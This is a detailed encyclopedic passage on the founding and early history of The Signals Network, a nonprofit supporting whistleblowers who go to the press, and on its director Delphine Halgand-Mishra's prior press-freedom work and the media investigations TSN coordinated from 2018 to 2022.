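# The Signals Network: its founding and history under Delphine Halgand-Mishra

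## Delphine Halgand-Mishra's press-freedom work before 2017

The Signals Network (TSN) is a small American nonprofit that supports people who have given the press information of public interest, usually about their employers. The French entrepreneur Gilles Raymond founded it in 2017, and Delphine Halgand-Mishra, a former journalist and press-freedom campaigner, runs it as executive director. According to its *About Us* page, its support covers legal representation, counselling, digital and physical security, dealings with the media, grants, and job searches.

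A whistleblower is a person who discloses, or considers disclosing, a harm to the public interest that they learned of through work. A source is a person who gives information to a journalist, named or unnamed. An engineer who reports a falsified safety test only to a regulator is a whistleblower but not a source. A minister's aide who tells a reporter about a coming reshuffle is only a source. TSN works mainly with people who are both. Halgand-Mishra (2025) gave TSN's mission as protecting "sources & whistleblowers" who take information of public importance to the press, in *GIJN 2025*, her slides for the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN).

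She came to that work from an organisation that defends journalists.

### Reporters Without Borders and the Washington office

Halgand-Mishra, whom press reports of the period call Delphine Halgand, took a master's degree in journalism at Sciences Po, a university in Paris. She then covered economics for French publications including *Le Monde*, *Les Echos* and *L'Express*, writing mainly on international politics and macroeconomics. After that she became the attaché in charge of outreach at the French Embassy in Washington. These details come from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Delphine Halgand*, a short biography on a US government site. The Signals Network later published a biography that repeats them in almost the same words, so the two are best treated as one account, probably her own.

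In December 2011, Halgand-Mishra became director of the Washington office of Reporters Without Borders (RSF), a press-freedom organisation founded in 1985 and based in Paris. Margaux Ewen, who later led RSF's North American work, told a congressional human rights commission that it had correspondents in 130 countries, a dozen offices and consultative status at the United Nations.

Much of RSF's work is casework. When a government jails a journalist, RSF publishes the circumstances of the arrest and the charges, circulates petitions, writes to the officials responsible and publicly supports the family's appeals. For example, after an Algerian court sentenced the French reporter Christophe Gleizes to seven years in prison, RSF backed his mother's request for a presidential pardon (Reporters Without Borders, *#FreeGleizes*, 2025). RSF also lobbies governments and sometimes sues them. In March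 2025 it sued the Trump administration over the dismantling of the agency that funds the broadcaster Voice of America (Reporters Without Borders, *RSF News*, 2025). Its best-known product is the World Press Freedom Index, a yearly ranking of 180 countries by press freedom.

Halgand ran the organisation's activities in the United States and spoke for it there. She appeared on American and foreign television and lectured at universities such as Harvard and Yale. She also advocated for what her biography calls "journalists, bloggers and media rights worldwide", a list that does not include journalists' sources.

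According to TSN's biography, she held the post for six years as North America Director. The length is about right, since she was still in the job in May 2017, almost five and a half years after she started. The title is less certain because RSF's own releases in 2016 and the announcements of an award she received in 2017 list her as US Director. The broader title either came late in her tenure or is a later description of the same job. Ewen joined the US office as advocacy and communications director in July 2015, according to Inter-American Dialogue's *Margaux Ewen*, and so was there for the busiest months of the campaigns described below.

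### Jason Rezaian

Plain-clothes members of Iran's Revolutionary Guards arrested Jason Rezaian, the Tehran correspondent of *The Washington Post*, at his home on 22 July 2014. They also arrested his wife, the journalist Yeganeh Salehi, and two other US citizens. The authorities provisionally released the other three within months but kept Rezaian, a dual American and Iranian national, in the security wing of Evin prison, with long periods in solitary confinement. In April 2015 his lawyer said he was accused of spying, cooperating with hostile governments, gathering confidential information and spreading propaganda against the state. She had just had her first meeting with him since taking the case in early March.

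Reporters Without Borders (2015) protested that month that rival factions in Tehran were using Rezaian against each other in their dispute over the nuclear talks with the United States. It criticised the American and Iranian governments for not making the release of journalists a priority in those talks. RSF had by then relayed a petition for his freedom with more than 400,000 signatures. Its secretary-general, Christophe Deloire, had joined about a dozen prominent figures, including Noam Chomsky and the *Post*'s editor Martin Baron, in a letter to the head of Iran's judiciary.

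A famous newspaper and a determined family helped the campaign. On the 500th day of Rezaian's imprisonment, his brother Ali took a petition with more than 500,000 signatures to the Iranian mission. "We're fortunate that it is a case that the press wants to cover," he said in CNNMoney's *Free Jason Rezaian petition delivered to Iranians on 500th day of prison* (2015).

Iran freed Rezaian on 16 January 2016, after 544 days. The Committee to Protect Journalists' *Washington Post reporter Jason Rezaian is free, Iran news outlet says* (2016) described the release as part of a prisoner swap. The diplomat Brett McGurk was the lead American negotiator. According to the James W. Foley Legacy Foundation, he spent 14 months on talks that brought home Rezaian and two other Americans.

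RSF helped keep Rezaian's case in public view, as did the *Post*, his family, other press-freedom groups and half a million signatories. The attention may have made it harder for Washington to leave him behind, but two governments made the exchange. GIJN's *A New Collaboration Sets a Higher Bar for Working with Whistleblowers*, a later profile of TSN, described Halgand as "involved in the release", which is too generous if it suggests she took part in the negotiations. Her own part is also hard to separate from that of her colleagues, since the April 2015 statement names only two RSF officials, Deloire and the head of the Iran desk, Reza Moini.

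On 1 May 2017 the James W. Foley Legacy Foundation gave Halgand its American Hostage Freedom Award at a dinner in Washington. Diane Foley started the foundation after her son James, an American conflict reporter held hostage in Syria, was murdered in 2014. It campaigns for American hostages and for the safety of journalists. CNN, whose correspondent Arwa Damon received the foundation's humanitarian award the same evening, identified Halgand in its announcement as US Director of RSF. TSN's biography says that she won the prize for "her work assisting American journalists detained abroad". New America's *Journalism in Hostile Environments*, the notice for a panel with that year's winners, gave combined reasons for all three awards, including advocacy for Americans held hostage. Neither text singles out the Rezaian case. In 2019 the foundation gave the same award to McGurk.

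### Jeffrey Sterling

Halgand has named a different case, that of the prisoner Jeffrey Sterling, as her reason for joining TSN. Sterling, who was not a journalist, worked for the CIA from 1993 until early 2002. Between November 1998 and May 2000, in an operation code-named Merlin, he handled a Russian scientist through whom the agency passed deliberately flawed nuclear blueprints to Iran, hoping to delay its weapons programme.

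Sterling, who is black, fell out with the CIA over race. He recalls a supervisor telling him that he had lost a posting to Germany because he would "stick out as a big black guy speaking Farsi". He filed a discrimination complaint, the CIA dismissed him, and a judge threw out his lawsuit after the government argued that a trial would expose state secrets. In March 2003 he told staff of the Senate Intelligence Committee that Merlin had been botched and might have taught the Iranians something useful. The law allowed him to take his concerns to the committee, so doing this makes him a whistleblower, whatever else he did.

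Three years later James Risen, a reporter for *The New York Times*, published the book *State of War*, which described Merlin as a reckless failure. In December 2010 a grand jury indicted Sterling for giving Risen the information, mainly under the Espionage Act, the 1917 law that prosecutors use against people who disclose national defence secrets without authority. In January 2015 a jury in Virginia convicted him on all nine counts, which included obstruction of justice. Judge Leonie Brinkema sentenced him in May to 42 months in prison, although federal guidelines had recommended 19 to 24 years.

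Prosecutors argued that Sterling leaked out of revenge because the CIA would not settle his claims on his terms. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former CIA Officer Sentenced to 42 Months in Prison*, US attorney Dana Boente said that Sterling had acted "for his own vindictive purposes". Sterling denies being the source. He did not testify at his trial, but he told The Washington Post for *He was fired from the CIA and jailed for a leak* (2016) that he had never given Risen classified information, for the book or for anything else, and that he knew Risen because Risen had written about his discrimination suit.

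The prosecutors' evidence was mostly records of phone calls and short emails between the two men from 2001 to 2005. They had no recording of any call, and the emails did not mention CIA programmes, according to The Intercept's *Jeffrey Sterling Took On the CIA and Lost Everything* (2015). Brinkema acknowledged that the case was circumstantial but called the evidence "very powerful". In June 2017, the appeals court found that the government had brought one count in the wrong place but otherwise affirmed the convictions, according to the Knight Institute's *Appellate Ct. Op., United States v. Sterling* (2017).

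RSF took up the case because it believed the conviction set a dangerous precedent for anyone who speaks to a reporter. On 15 October 2015, RSF and two activist groups, ExposeFacts and RootsAction, held a press conference in Washington at which Sterling's wife, Holly, a social worker, read from an open letter asking President Obama to pardon him. Reporters Without Borders (2015) said that no wife of a convicted whistleblower had made such an appearance before. A petition followed in December. Holly Sterling started it, according to The Intercept's *Wife of CIA Whistleblower Jeffrey Sterling Asks Obama to Pardon Him* (2016), but RSF's own news list says that RSF launched it.

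In February 2016, Halgand spoke for RSF at a second press conference with Holly Sterling, before supporters walked to the White House with the petition signatures. RSF counted more than 150,000 signatures, while the *Post* reported just under 150,000. In Reporters Without Borders' *RSF delivers Jeffrey Sterling's petition to the White House* (2016), Halgand asked how "the mere existence of contact" between a former CIA officer and a journalist could be enough to convict someone of espionage.

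Her question about the proof was fair. In October, RSF had gone further and claimed that Sterling was in jail "for merely talking to a journalist regularly", which misdescribes the offence. The jury convicted him of disclosing secrets, not of talking to a journalist. It inferred the disclosure from the pattern of calls and emails, his knowledge of the operation and his grievance. RSF thought that inference too weak, which is a defensible view.

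The petition did not free Sterling, who left prison in January 2018 after serving most of his term, according to the case history in FAS's *USA v. Jeffrey Alexander Sterling*. When GIJN's reporter asked Halgand later that year about her move to TSN, she recalled trying to draw attention to the injustice done to Sterling and to how little help he had, "and nobody cared."

The remark is not literally true, since well over a hundred thousand people signed, the scholar Cornel West spoke at the February press conference, and Archbishop Desmond Tutu wrote to the judge before sentencing. It makes more sense when compared with the support Risen received. The Justice Department had tried for years to make the reporter name his source, and he had refused, at the risk of jail. At the Fourth Circuit (2013), the federal appeals court for the region, the organisations supporting him included National Public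 Radio, NBCUniversal, Reuters America, Time Inc., *The Washington Post* and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. Risen lost there, but the government dropped its demand shortly before the trial of the man accused of being his source, which went ahead. The Government Accountability Project's *Former CIA Employee Convicted of Violating Espionage Act* credited the government's decision to drop the demand to "overwhelming pressure" from news organisations and dozens of prize-winning journalists.

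Sterling told the *Post* that he had felt like a sideshow in his own case. He wrote from prison that there was an outcry over whether Risen would have to testify "and no real concern for whether I was innocent or not".

The news organisations had understandable reasons for the imbalance. A ruling that reporters must testify in criminal trials affects every newsroom, so each of them had a stake in Risen's appeal. Sterling's guilt or innocence seemed to concern only him, and a media company that spoke up for him would have had to take a view on the facts. Because he denied being the source, his supporters also could not defend him by arguing that the leak was a public service.

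Risen and Sterling also had conflicting interests, which the phrase "press freedom" tends to obscure. Risen's silence protected whoever had talked to him, but if Sterling was telling the truth, it was also helping to keep Sterling in prison. Sterling maintained that Risen's testimony would have exonerated him. His lawyers took no position on whether the court should compel it. Holly Sterling remembered asking them, "Why can't he just get up there and say it wasn't Jeffrey?"

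Press-freedom groups do sometimes stand up for sources. RSF supported Sterling, though its help came after the verdict, and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press later filed a brief at the sentencing of Daniel Hale, who had disclosed documents about the American drone programme, as it reported in *Daniel Hale sentenced to 45 months*. But both groups' mandates were written for journalists, and these efforts were at the edge of them.

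RSF treated the Sterlings much as it treats the family of a jailed reporter, with a press conference, a petition and a plea for clemency. A jailed reporter often has an employer's support as well, as Rezaian had from the *Post*. But Sterling's employer, a health insurer where he investigated fraud, dismissed him within days of his arrest because he had not come to work. He then waited four years for his trial, unable to find another job. Legal fees ruined the couple's finances, and they kept their house only because strangers donated money online. After the verdict, Norman Solomon, an activist who had attended every day of the trial, used his own frequent-flier miles to get them home to Missouri.

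## The founding in 2017 and the gap it was meant to fill

Halgand-Mishra said she joined TSN because of the Sterling case, but the organisation began with Gilles Raymond's money. In 2016 Cheetah Mobile bought News Republic, Raymond's second media business. GIJN reports that the price was $57 million and that Raymond gave TSN about $300,000 in seed funding.

### Who founded it

Raymond described TSN as "the press freedom organization I founded" in *Whistleblowers Need A Safety Net, So We Made One*, an opinion piece he wrote for BuzzFeed News when TSN's first project began in June 2018. The Signals Network (2018) introduced him as "Founder and Chairman" in the project's press release. The Intercept (2018), which took part in the project, also named only him as founder.

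Other accounts describe the founding differently. *The Signals Network (International)*, TSN's entry in the directory of the Whistleblowing International Network, an association it belongs to, says that "journalists, whistleblowers and lawyers" founded TSN. Halgand-Mishra has written that she founded TSN with the support of its board, though in the same account she called Raymond the founding chairman. The Signals Network's *TSN Media Sponsors 2023* (2023), a fundraising brochure, gives her title as "Founding Executive Director". That normally means the first person to run an organisation, who need not have founded it.

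The collective version has some basis. ProPublica's *The Signals Network Inc*, a digest of TSN's tax filings, lists four unpaid board members for the year to June 2018: Raymond (chair), Peter Bale, Dan Gillmor and Antoine Deltour. Gillmor is a journalist and author. Deltour, a former auditor at PwC in Luxembourg, was the main whistleblower in the LuxLeaks tax affair. The lawyer Ben Wizner, who represents Edward Snowden, was an adviser by mid-2020. So journalists, a whistleblower and a lawyer helped early on, but a list of founders is incomplete without the entrepreneur who paid for the organisation.

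The accounts support Raymond's claim. TSN received $250,000 in its first accounting year, all of it in gifts, and $100,293 in the next. GIJN published its figure of about $300,000 in the summer of 2018, so it was either rounded up or included money still to come. Charities do not have to publish their donors' names, but in its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for the year to June 2019, TSN had to report how far its large donors' gifts exceeded 2% of its total income. The amounts fit two large donors who gave $350,000 between them over the two years, with $293 from everyone else. If GIJN's figure is roughly right, Raymond was by far the larger of the two. TSN also reported $80,000 in loans involving its directors or officers. Its debts rose by about that much during the year, so it was probably the borrower.

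The filings also suggest that Halgand-Mishra started around November 2017. TSN paid her $120,000 in the year to June 2019, or $10,000 a month. At that rate, the $80,000 of executive pay it reported for the previous year would cover eight months, and the $20,000 it reported for her alone, apparently for the calendar year 2017, would cover two. A November start would also fit the six years at RSF in her biography, counted from December 2011. She may have helped TSN before it could pay her.

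Raymond therefore has the better claim to be called the founder. Halgand-Mishra joined within months and did much of the work of building the organization. She and Raymond toured European capitals and Washington together to recruit newsrooms. Claire Newell, investigations editor of *The Daily Telegraph*, said in Tobitt's *Telegraph joins four US and European publishers to launch collaborative investigation* that her paper had been talking to TSN since 2017. Raymond remained chairman through the filing for the year to June 2025, and The Signals Network's *Board, Advisors and Friends* still lists him as a director.

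### What newsrooms could not do for their sources

Holger Stark, head of investigations at the German weekly *Die Zeit*, told GIJN that at least three of his major stories had collapsed because a potential whistleblower withdrew. He and his colleagues had lacked the knowledge and resources to guarantee the legal, physical, reputational or psychological protection the person needed.

Stark had also worked on two of the largest leaks of the period, Chelsea Manning's in 2010 and Snowden's in 2013. In both cases the reporters had to deal with their sources' legal, personal and practical troubles as well as the story. "As journalists we found it overwhelming," he said.

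More money would not have solved this, because a newspaper that pays a source's rent or legal bills gives readers, and perhaps a court, reason to suspect that it bought the story. Halgand-Mishra said in the 2023 brochure that the media cannot provide legal support or safe housing "for ethical reasons". News organisations could avoid a conflict of interest over any particular whistleblower by sponsoring TSN, which would choose whom to help.

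Stark did not identify his three lost stories, so nobody outside his newsroom can check why the sources withdrew. Some of them may have feared losing their careers, which no support group could have prevented. But his account is plausible, and he has unusual experience of such cases.

More surprisingly, the founders said that whistleblowers wanted psychological support. Raymond called it "the number one need they expressed". Halgand-Mishra put it more cautiously to GIJN, which reported her as saying that psychological and emotional support were among the key needs nobody was meeting. Neither said how many whistleblowers they had asked or how they had chosen them.

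The difference between the two versions matters because a whistleblower facing prosecution may need a lawyer most but already have one, and so mention counselling as what is missing. The statements from early supporters on The Signals Network's website are mixed. Stéphanie Gibaud, who exposed practices at the bank UBS, wrote of "retaliation, ostracization and loneliness". Tyler Shultz, a whistleblower at the blood-testing company Theranos, wished he had had someone he could trust to help him decide what to tell and to whom. Deltour put legal support first in his list of what TSN offered. TSN chose which statements to publish, so they are weak evidence, but they suggest that Halgand-Mishra's version is safer than Raymond's.

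### The law and the other support groups

American law protected some whistleblowers from retaliation, depending on whom they told. In February 2018 the Supreme Court narrowed one of these protections. Paul Somers, a vice-president of the property company Digital Realty Trust, said that it had fired him in 2014, shortly after he reported suspected securities violations to senior management. He sued under the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law that lets whistleblowers sue their employers for retaliation. The justices ruled unanimously that he could not sue under the act because he had never reported the matter to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), according to ABA Journal's *Whistleblowers aren't protected by Dodd-Frank absent SEC complaint, Supreme Court rules*. Lower courts had disagreed on whether whistleblowers had to report to the SEC first, according to Naked Capitalism's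 *Supreme Court Narrows Dodd-Frank SEC Whistleblower Protections* (2018).

One Washington lawyer called the decision the "greatest loss for whistleblowers in 50 years". *Los Angeles Times* columnist Michael Hiltzik quoted that remark in July 2018 and presented the ruling as background to TSN's rise, according to Today's General Counsel's *Internet Entrepreneur Establishes Whistleblower Support Organization* (2018). The lawyer was exaggerating, because an older law, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, still covered people who complained only inside their company. But it gave them only 180 days to act, and Somers, who did not use it, sued seven months after losing his job, according to SCOTUSblog.

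The ruling illustrates the problem, though it came after TSN was founded and so cannot have been a reason for founding it. Under the Court's reading, someone who took evidence of securities fraud only to a newspaper had no claim under Dodd-Frank either. Suing is also slow. Four years after Somers lost his job, the courts were still deciding whether the law applied to him.

The founders' talk of a gap tends to obscure the other groups already working in this area. The Government Accountability Project had employed Tom Devine, now its legal director, since 1979. In 2017, according to GIJN, it and the Society of Professional Journalists published a guide for journalists on working with whistleblowers. The Courage Foundation had been raising money since 2013 for the legal defence of people such as Snowden and Manning. Its original name, the Journalistic Source Protection Defence Fund, would almost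 have suited TSN. In 2017 John Tye, a former State Department official, and the lawyer Mark Zaid formed Whistleblower Aid, which offers free legal help along with support and security services.

In France, 17 associations and unions created the Maison des Lanceurs d'Alerte ("whistleblowers' house") on 22 October 2018, four months after TSN's public launch. The Maison had helped more than 400 whistleblowers by April 2025, according to its *Médiatiser une alerte*.

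Some legal help for whistleblowers already existed, but it was scarce. TSN's plan was less common because it included counselling and housing as well as lawyers, and a formal arrangement with newsrooms before any source had come forward.

### How the 2018 model worked

TSN first brought together representatives of more than half a dozen news outlets in France in late winter. It asked each to propose three subjects that would benefit from a public appeal to whistleblowers. Many listed abuses in the pharmaceutical industry or government corruption, but only the misuse of "big data", meaning personal information collected on a huge scale, was on every list. They chose it by vote in March 2018.

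Halgand-Mishra said this was two weeks before the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which newspapers reported that a political data firm had harvested the details of 50 million Facebook users. The project looked like a response to that scandal when it became public on 21 June, but if her dating is right, the timing was a coincidence.

Five organisations signed up: *Die Zeit*, the French site Mediapart, *The Daily Telegraph*, The Intercept in the United States and WikiTribune, a news site started by Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales. They formed a media consortium, a group of news organisations that share tips and evidence and publish on an agreed date. Together they had more than 30 full-time investigative journalists and an audience of 46 million.

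The partners began by publishing a joint call for information. Whistleblowers could reply by encrypted email or through a shared number on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. All the partners received each message at the same time and took turns monitoring the channels. TSN did not receive the information. The Telegraph's 2019 version of the appeal, *The Big Data Call for information*, told sources that nobody would answer phone calls to the number and warned that others might be able to trace their emails.

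A source who wanted legal advice at this stage could ask the journalists for a referral. TSN supplied a list of lawyers willing to work for free, including Wizner and William Bourdon, who had represented several well-known European sources. The partners then chose and reported the stories together, without TSN's involvement. They held a weekly call and planned to adapt the stories for their own readers. Any partner could decide not to publish.

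TSN would offer its own support only after publication. In the launch press release, Deltour listed six kinds: legal support, confidentiality, psychological support, management of media relations, advocacy and "temporary retreat", which meant safe housing. The release described him only as the LuxLeaks whistleblower, although he was also TSN's treasurer.

Raymond wrote that a panel of legal experts, "a trusted whistleblower" and a media representative would vet each applicant for TSN's help, considering the public interest of the disclosure and the person's risk of exposure. He wanted this check partly because some supposed whistleblowers might be working for governments or for the rich and powerful.

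Halgand-Mishra had a legal reason for making sources wait. The law gives conversations with a lawyer, and in many places with a journalist, some protection from disclosure in court. A charity worker who knows a source's name may have no such protection, and an employer or prosecutor could try to force the worker to reveal it. "We don't want to be a potential weakness in any legal case," Halgand-Mishra told GIJN. That danger largely disappeared once a whistleblower's name was public.

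The wait was sensible, but it left Stark's problem only partly solved. His sources had withdrawn before publication because he could not guarantee their protection. Under the new model he could offer them a lawyer immediately, but he could say only that a panel might later approve counselling or a safe place to live. The Intercept gave its readers the same caveat, saying that TSN could help in "selected … appropriate cases".

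Snowden gave the project its best-known endorsement. He said that in 2013 sources had to assemble this kind of support "journalist by journalist, in total secrecy, and with crude tools". Halgand-Mishra told GIJN that he had insisted on including this criticism. Snowden added that "this time, the newsroom is ready" and that exposing wrongdoing had never been easier. Nobody could have known that in June 2018, when the partners had not yet published anything. Snowden also had a link to TSN, since his own lawyer was on its list.

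### The wording of the call and the doubts about the project

The partners' lawyers argued hard over the text of the appeal. Stark said some phrases would have been acceptable in Europe, but that American prosecutors might have treated them as incitement to commit a crime or to break a contract illegally. The partners therefore wrote only that they welcomed information "from whistleblowers within the technology industry", and did not mention confidential documents.

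The 2019 version kept that formula. It asked people acting in good faith for "specific evidence of wrongdoing" and included technical instructions for sending documents. Readers would have understood what the journalists hoped to receive, but the journalists had not asked anyone to steal it.

The call was also broad, covering data used in social media, marketing, healthcare, law enforcement, "machine learning/AI, or any other field". Stark saw this as a strength, because carmakers and health insurers, like the large technology firms, were collecting personal data. GIJN's reporter, Rowan Philp, noted that nobody yet knew which of these fields the project would tackle.

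Philp also found that the partners could not say in detail how they would check and report incoming claims together. Five newsrooms in four countries had agreed on an embargo and a rota before they had a case to test them on. Halgand-Mishra conceded that some of the media outlets TSN had invited did not join. Newell said TSN had met several British publications, of which only the *Telegraph* and WikiTribune were among the partners. Doug Haddix, the director of the American association Investigative Reporters and Editors, thought the approach was "promising".

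The membership soon changed. The Spanish daily *El Mundo* and the Swiss magazine *Republik* joined in January 2019, and the *Miami Herald* and its parent company, McClatchy, joined in June, according to The Signals Network's *Coordinated Investigation on Misuse of Big Data* (2018, later updated). WikiTribune was no longer listed. By then the call had led to a first joint investigation, into links between Russian disinformation and a Spanish company.

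### San Francisco, Paris and New York

TSN began as a San Francisco organisation, at least on paper. Its launch press release had a San Francisco dateline, and its tax return for the year to June 2019 gave an address on Bush Street. But it reported no spending on rent or utilities that year, and its contact number had a Washington area code. The address was probably used for post, and the executive director, then its only paid officer, probably worked elsewhere.

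There is no confirmation that TSN ever obtained charity tax status in France, set up a French legal entity or had a staffed office there. In 2018 it was seeking a French equivalent of its 501(c)(3) status, the US tax status of a charity, and Halgand-Mishra has called it a French-American organisation. However, TSN stated in its return for the year to June 2019 that it had no office outside the United States. Some later press releases carry datelines from Paris or New York, which show where TSN issued a statement but not that it had premises there. The footer of The Signals Network's *Support whistleblowers* (2025) mentions only the American charity.

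TSN's present American base is also uncertain. *The Signals Network*, an entry in Find Your News' directory of non-profit newsrooms, still places it in San Francisco. The MacArthur Foundation's page of the same name, which lists grants from 2025 and 2026, gives New York. The foundation's page is probably the better guide because it is tied to recent payments, but TSN's own *About Us* page gives no address.

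## Joint investigations and the first protected whistleblowers, 2018 to 2022

TSN's media partners published their first joint investigation on 15 May 2019, according to InPublishing's *First investigation published by media partners of The Signals Network*. They had called for information on the misuse of big data eleven months earlier. Four more investigations followed by May 2022. TSN also began helping individuals in these years. Two of the earliest whose cases are public, the hacker Rui Pinto and a nuclear engineer known as "Hugo", were not involved in any of the five investigations.

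### How the partners worked

The partners kept to the 2018 plan of sharing every message at once and conferring weekly. Each partner could write about any tip but shared its reporting with the others. They followed up leads as a team, told each other which format and angle they had chosen, and published under a common embargo. TSN handled the logistics.

Editor & Publisher's *The Signals Network Aims to Protect Whistleblowers* described TSN as running the weekly meetings. If it did, it was more involved with the tips than the 2018 plan suggested, although it could have run the meetings without learning any source's name.

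| Published | Investigation | News partners | Combined audience, according to TSN |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | Russian disinformation | *Die Zeit*, *El Mundo*, Mediapart, *Republik*, *The Daily Telegraph* | 65 million |
| July 2020 | Plasma Files | Bastamag, *Die Zeit*, *El Mundo*, *Il Fatto Quotidiano*, Mediapart, McClatchy/*Miami Herald*, *NRC Handelsblad*, Radio France | 165 million |
| 2021 | Huawei | *El Mundo*, netzpolitik.org, *Republik*, *The Daily Telegraph* | No figure |
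| July 2021 | LuxLetters | *El Mundo*, Investigative Reporting Project Italy, *Le Monde*, *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, *Woxx* | 30 million |
| May 2022 | EdTech Exposed | 13 organisations, including *El Mundo*, Mediapart, *The Daily Telegraph* and *The Washington Post* | 185 million |

The audience figures are the partners' combined potential reach. They do not measure how many people read the stories or what changed as a result. Only *El Mundo* took part in all five projects.

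### A Russian "troll factory" and a Spanish company

The first stories were about Russia's "troll factory", an operation accused of spreading disinformation online to influence foreign elections. According to The Signals Network, they reported previously unknown connections between the center of that campaign and a Spanish company. The *Telegraph* reported that the factory may have used software by a UK-trained developer to sway the 2016 Brexit vote. Raymond made a stronger claim, saying the stories revealed "massive wrongdoings threatening our democracies".

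The call had sought people in the technology industry who knew of harm done by "powerful corporations with access to big data". The partners instead published a story about a foreign propaganda operation and one of its suspected suppliers. The story fit that theme only loosely and had little to do with the carmakers and health insurers that Stark had hoped the call would reach.

The source might also have found a publisher without the call. He took his allegations to the investigative website Bellingcat as well, and Bellingcat and the media partners joined forces when they realised they were working on the same story, as Tobitt (2019) reported in *Telegraph and four European partners publish first investigation*. Neither Tobitt nor TSN said that he had learned of the matter through his work, so it is unclear whether he was a whistleblower. Two of the original partners, WikiTribune and The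 Intercept, did not take part. WikiTribune had dropped its whole editorial team, and The Intercept was only considering joining for later stories.

The Signals Network's *TSN Past Media Collaborations* does not mention this investigation among its examples, let alone credit it with any effect.

### The Plasma Files

The second investigation clearly did rely on whistleblowers, but it concerned a medical device, not big data. The American company Haemonetics makes machines that draw a donor's blood, spin it in a disposable bowl to separate the plasma, and return the rest to the donor. Staff at some collection centres had found dark particles in the bowls or bags, raising fears that particles could enter a donor's bloodstream.

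Two former Haemonetics employees in France, managing director Alexandre Berthelot and senior technician Jean-Philippe Urrecho, had raised the problem inside the company without success. In late 2015 they began writing to French health agencies. Guylain Cabantous, a union official at the French public blood service, joined them, and Mediapart published its first investigation of the problem in February 2017. France suspended the collection kit in 2018.

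The most important official action therefore came two years before the consortium published. The partners worked for eight months, according to Il Fatto Quotidiano (2020), and added evidence from elsewhere. Whistleblowers gave them hundreds of internal documents, which recorded more than 150 reports of particles from American centres between 2005 and 2019, and others from more than two dozen places, according to the Miami Herald's *Plasma Files*. Haemonetics acknowledged over 2,000 such reports in 15 years but said they amounted to 0.0006% of 360 million procedures.

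The evidence of danger was weaker. In December 2018 the French medicines regulator, ANSM, reported that the particles were very probably clotted blood, based on its own tests and those of France's atomic energy commission. It saw no proven risk to donors at that stage. The *Herald* cited an earlier French finding of zinc and aluminium but did not mention the later tests. It did quote a German particle expert who said the risk could not be assessed from the data.

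The paper also reported 35 donor deaths after use of the machine since 2018, compared with five from 2010 to 2017, but noted that nothing connected them to the particles. Haemonetics told MassDevice for *Haemonetics blood collection devices could leave particles in donors* that the number rose because in 2018 it had begun reporting every donor death it heard of, even those from road accidents. The company also objected to the word "ban" because France had suspended one disposable kit, not the machine. The *Herald* had already reported that this was the only kit then in use with the machine, which remained out of use in France.

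That month TSN and the Maison des Lanceurs d'Alerte sent the French regulator a letter asking what had become of a withdrawn batch of kits (Maison des Lanceurs d'Alerte, 2020). TSN had now gone beyond logistics and was pressing an authority over a story it had coordinated. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration responded to the *Herald*'s specific questions with only a general statement about the safety of the blood supply.

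### Huawei and the LuxLetters

For the Huawei investigation, reporters interviewed many former employees of the Chinese technology company in Europe and reviewed internal documents. The *Telegraph* reported that Chinese staff who married Europeans risked having to leave Europe or lose their jobs. Netzpolitik.org wrote about a "wolf culture" of tight control. The trade site Telecoms.com was sceptical. Its article *International investigation alleges anti-Western discrimination within Huawei* pointed out that, according to a later passage in the *Telegraph*'s story, the penalty applied only to employees who refused an order to leave. It also said Huawei could have denied the claims more firmly if they were baseless.

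Former employees who describe such treatment can be whistleblowers, but The Signals Network's *International Investigation into Huawei Work Conditions* called them only "sources" and mentioned no legal support for them.

The LuxLetters stories appeared on 1 July 2021. The Signals Network's *International Investigation into the Luxletters* is dated 2020, a year too early. Agence Europe's *LuxLetters, Luxembourg’s tax practices under fire again* gives Thursday as the publication day, and 1 July fell on a Thursday in 2021, not in 2020.

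The stories concerned tax rulings, in which a tax authority confirms in writing how it will treat a company's plans. After the LuxLeaks affair of 2014, Deltour's case, exposed Luxembourg's generous rulings, the country came under pressure to share them with other governments. Sources told the partners that accounting and law firms had found a way to avoid this sharing. A firm would discuss a plan with senior tax officials, send them an "information letter", and take silence as consent. Because nobody classed the letters as rulings, Luxembourg did not report them to other governments, according to the Tax Justice Network's *EU and OECD half-measures fail to detect Luxembourg’s shadow tax rulings*. The Tax Justice Network, a campaign group, advised the reporters, so it was not a neutral judge of their findings.

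Luxembourg denied all the allegations. In the government's *LuxLetters*, the finance ministry argued that a letter that got no reply would be worthless to a company seeking legal certainty. It added that everyone who met tax officials had to sign a form accepting that silence was not binding. The number of formal rulings fell by more than 90% between 2015 and 2020, to 44. The government offered the fall as proof of reform, but it would also be consistent with a move from rulings to letters.

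The matter remains unproven. Lederman (2024), in a study of Luxembourg's rulings, still called the procedure "alleged". TSN wrote in 2021 of the "possible existence" of secret practices, but its later list of collaborations refers to "tax evasion practices in Luxembourg" without qualification. The clearest reaction came from Sven Giegold, a Green member of the European Parliament, who demanded an investigation by the European Commission, according to Greens/EFA's *LuxLetters show Luxembourg tried to bypass exchange of information implemented after LuxLeaks*.

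### EdTech Exposed

The last project was based on research by Human Rights Watch rather than on a whistleblower. The organization had examined online learning products that governments endorsed during the Covid-19 pandemic and found that the products monitored children without the consent of the children or their parents. It gave more than 25 journalists early access to its report and technical evidence. TSN spent six weeks making sure that each newsroom had material on its own region and could question the researchers.

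The Signals Network (2022) disclosed that Human Rights Watch also paid it to set up the consortium, but insisted that the journalists worked independently. The arrangement still differed from the original model, because Human Rights Watch was funding the coordination of reporting on its own research. Human Rights Watch planned to release its data two weeks after publication so that outsiders could test the findings.

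This project has the best evidence of impact, though the evidence comes from TSN itself. India's government acknowledged fault and promised to do better. In Brazil, a state government removed all tracking from its education website after a follow-up investigation by Human Rights Watch. One company changed its practices within 24 hours of publication. TSN also lists changes in France, Catalonia and Indonesia. Human Rights Watch presumably deserves most of the credit, since it did the research and kept pressing for change.

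### Rui Pinto and the Whistleblower Protection Program

In mid-2019, Halgand-Mishra told Editor & Publisher that TSN was supporting "half a dozen" whistleblowers in the United States and Europe, most of them unknown to the public. Raymond put the total TSN had protected at a dozen in July 2020, in TSN's *International Investigation into the Plasma Files*, and at two dozen when the Huawei stories appeared. The growth may have been slower than it looks, because Halgand-Mishra was counting current cases and Raymond was giving running totals.

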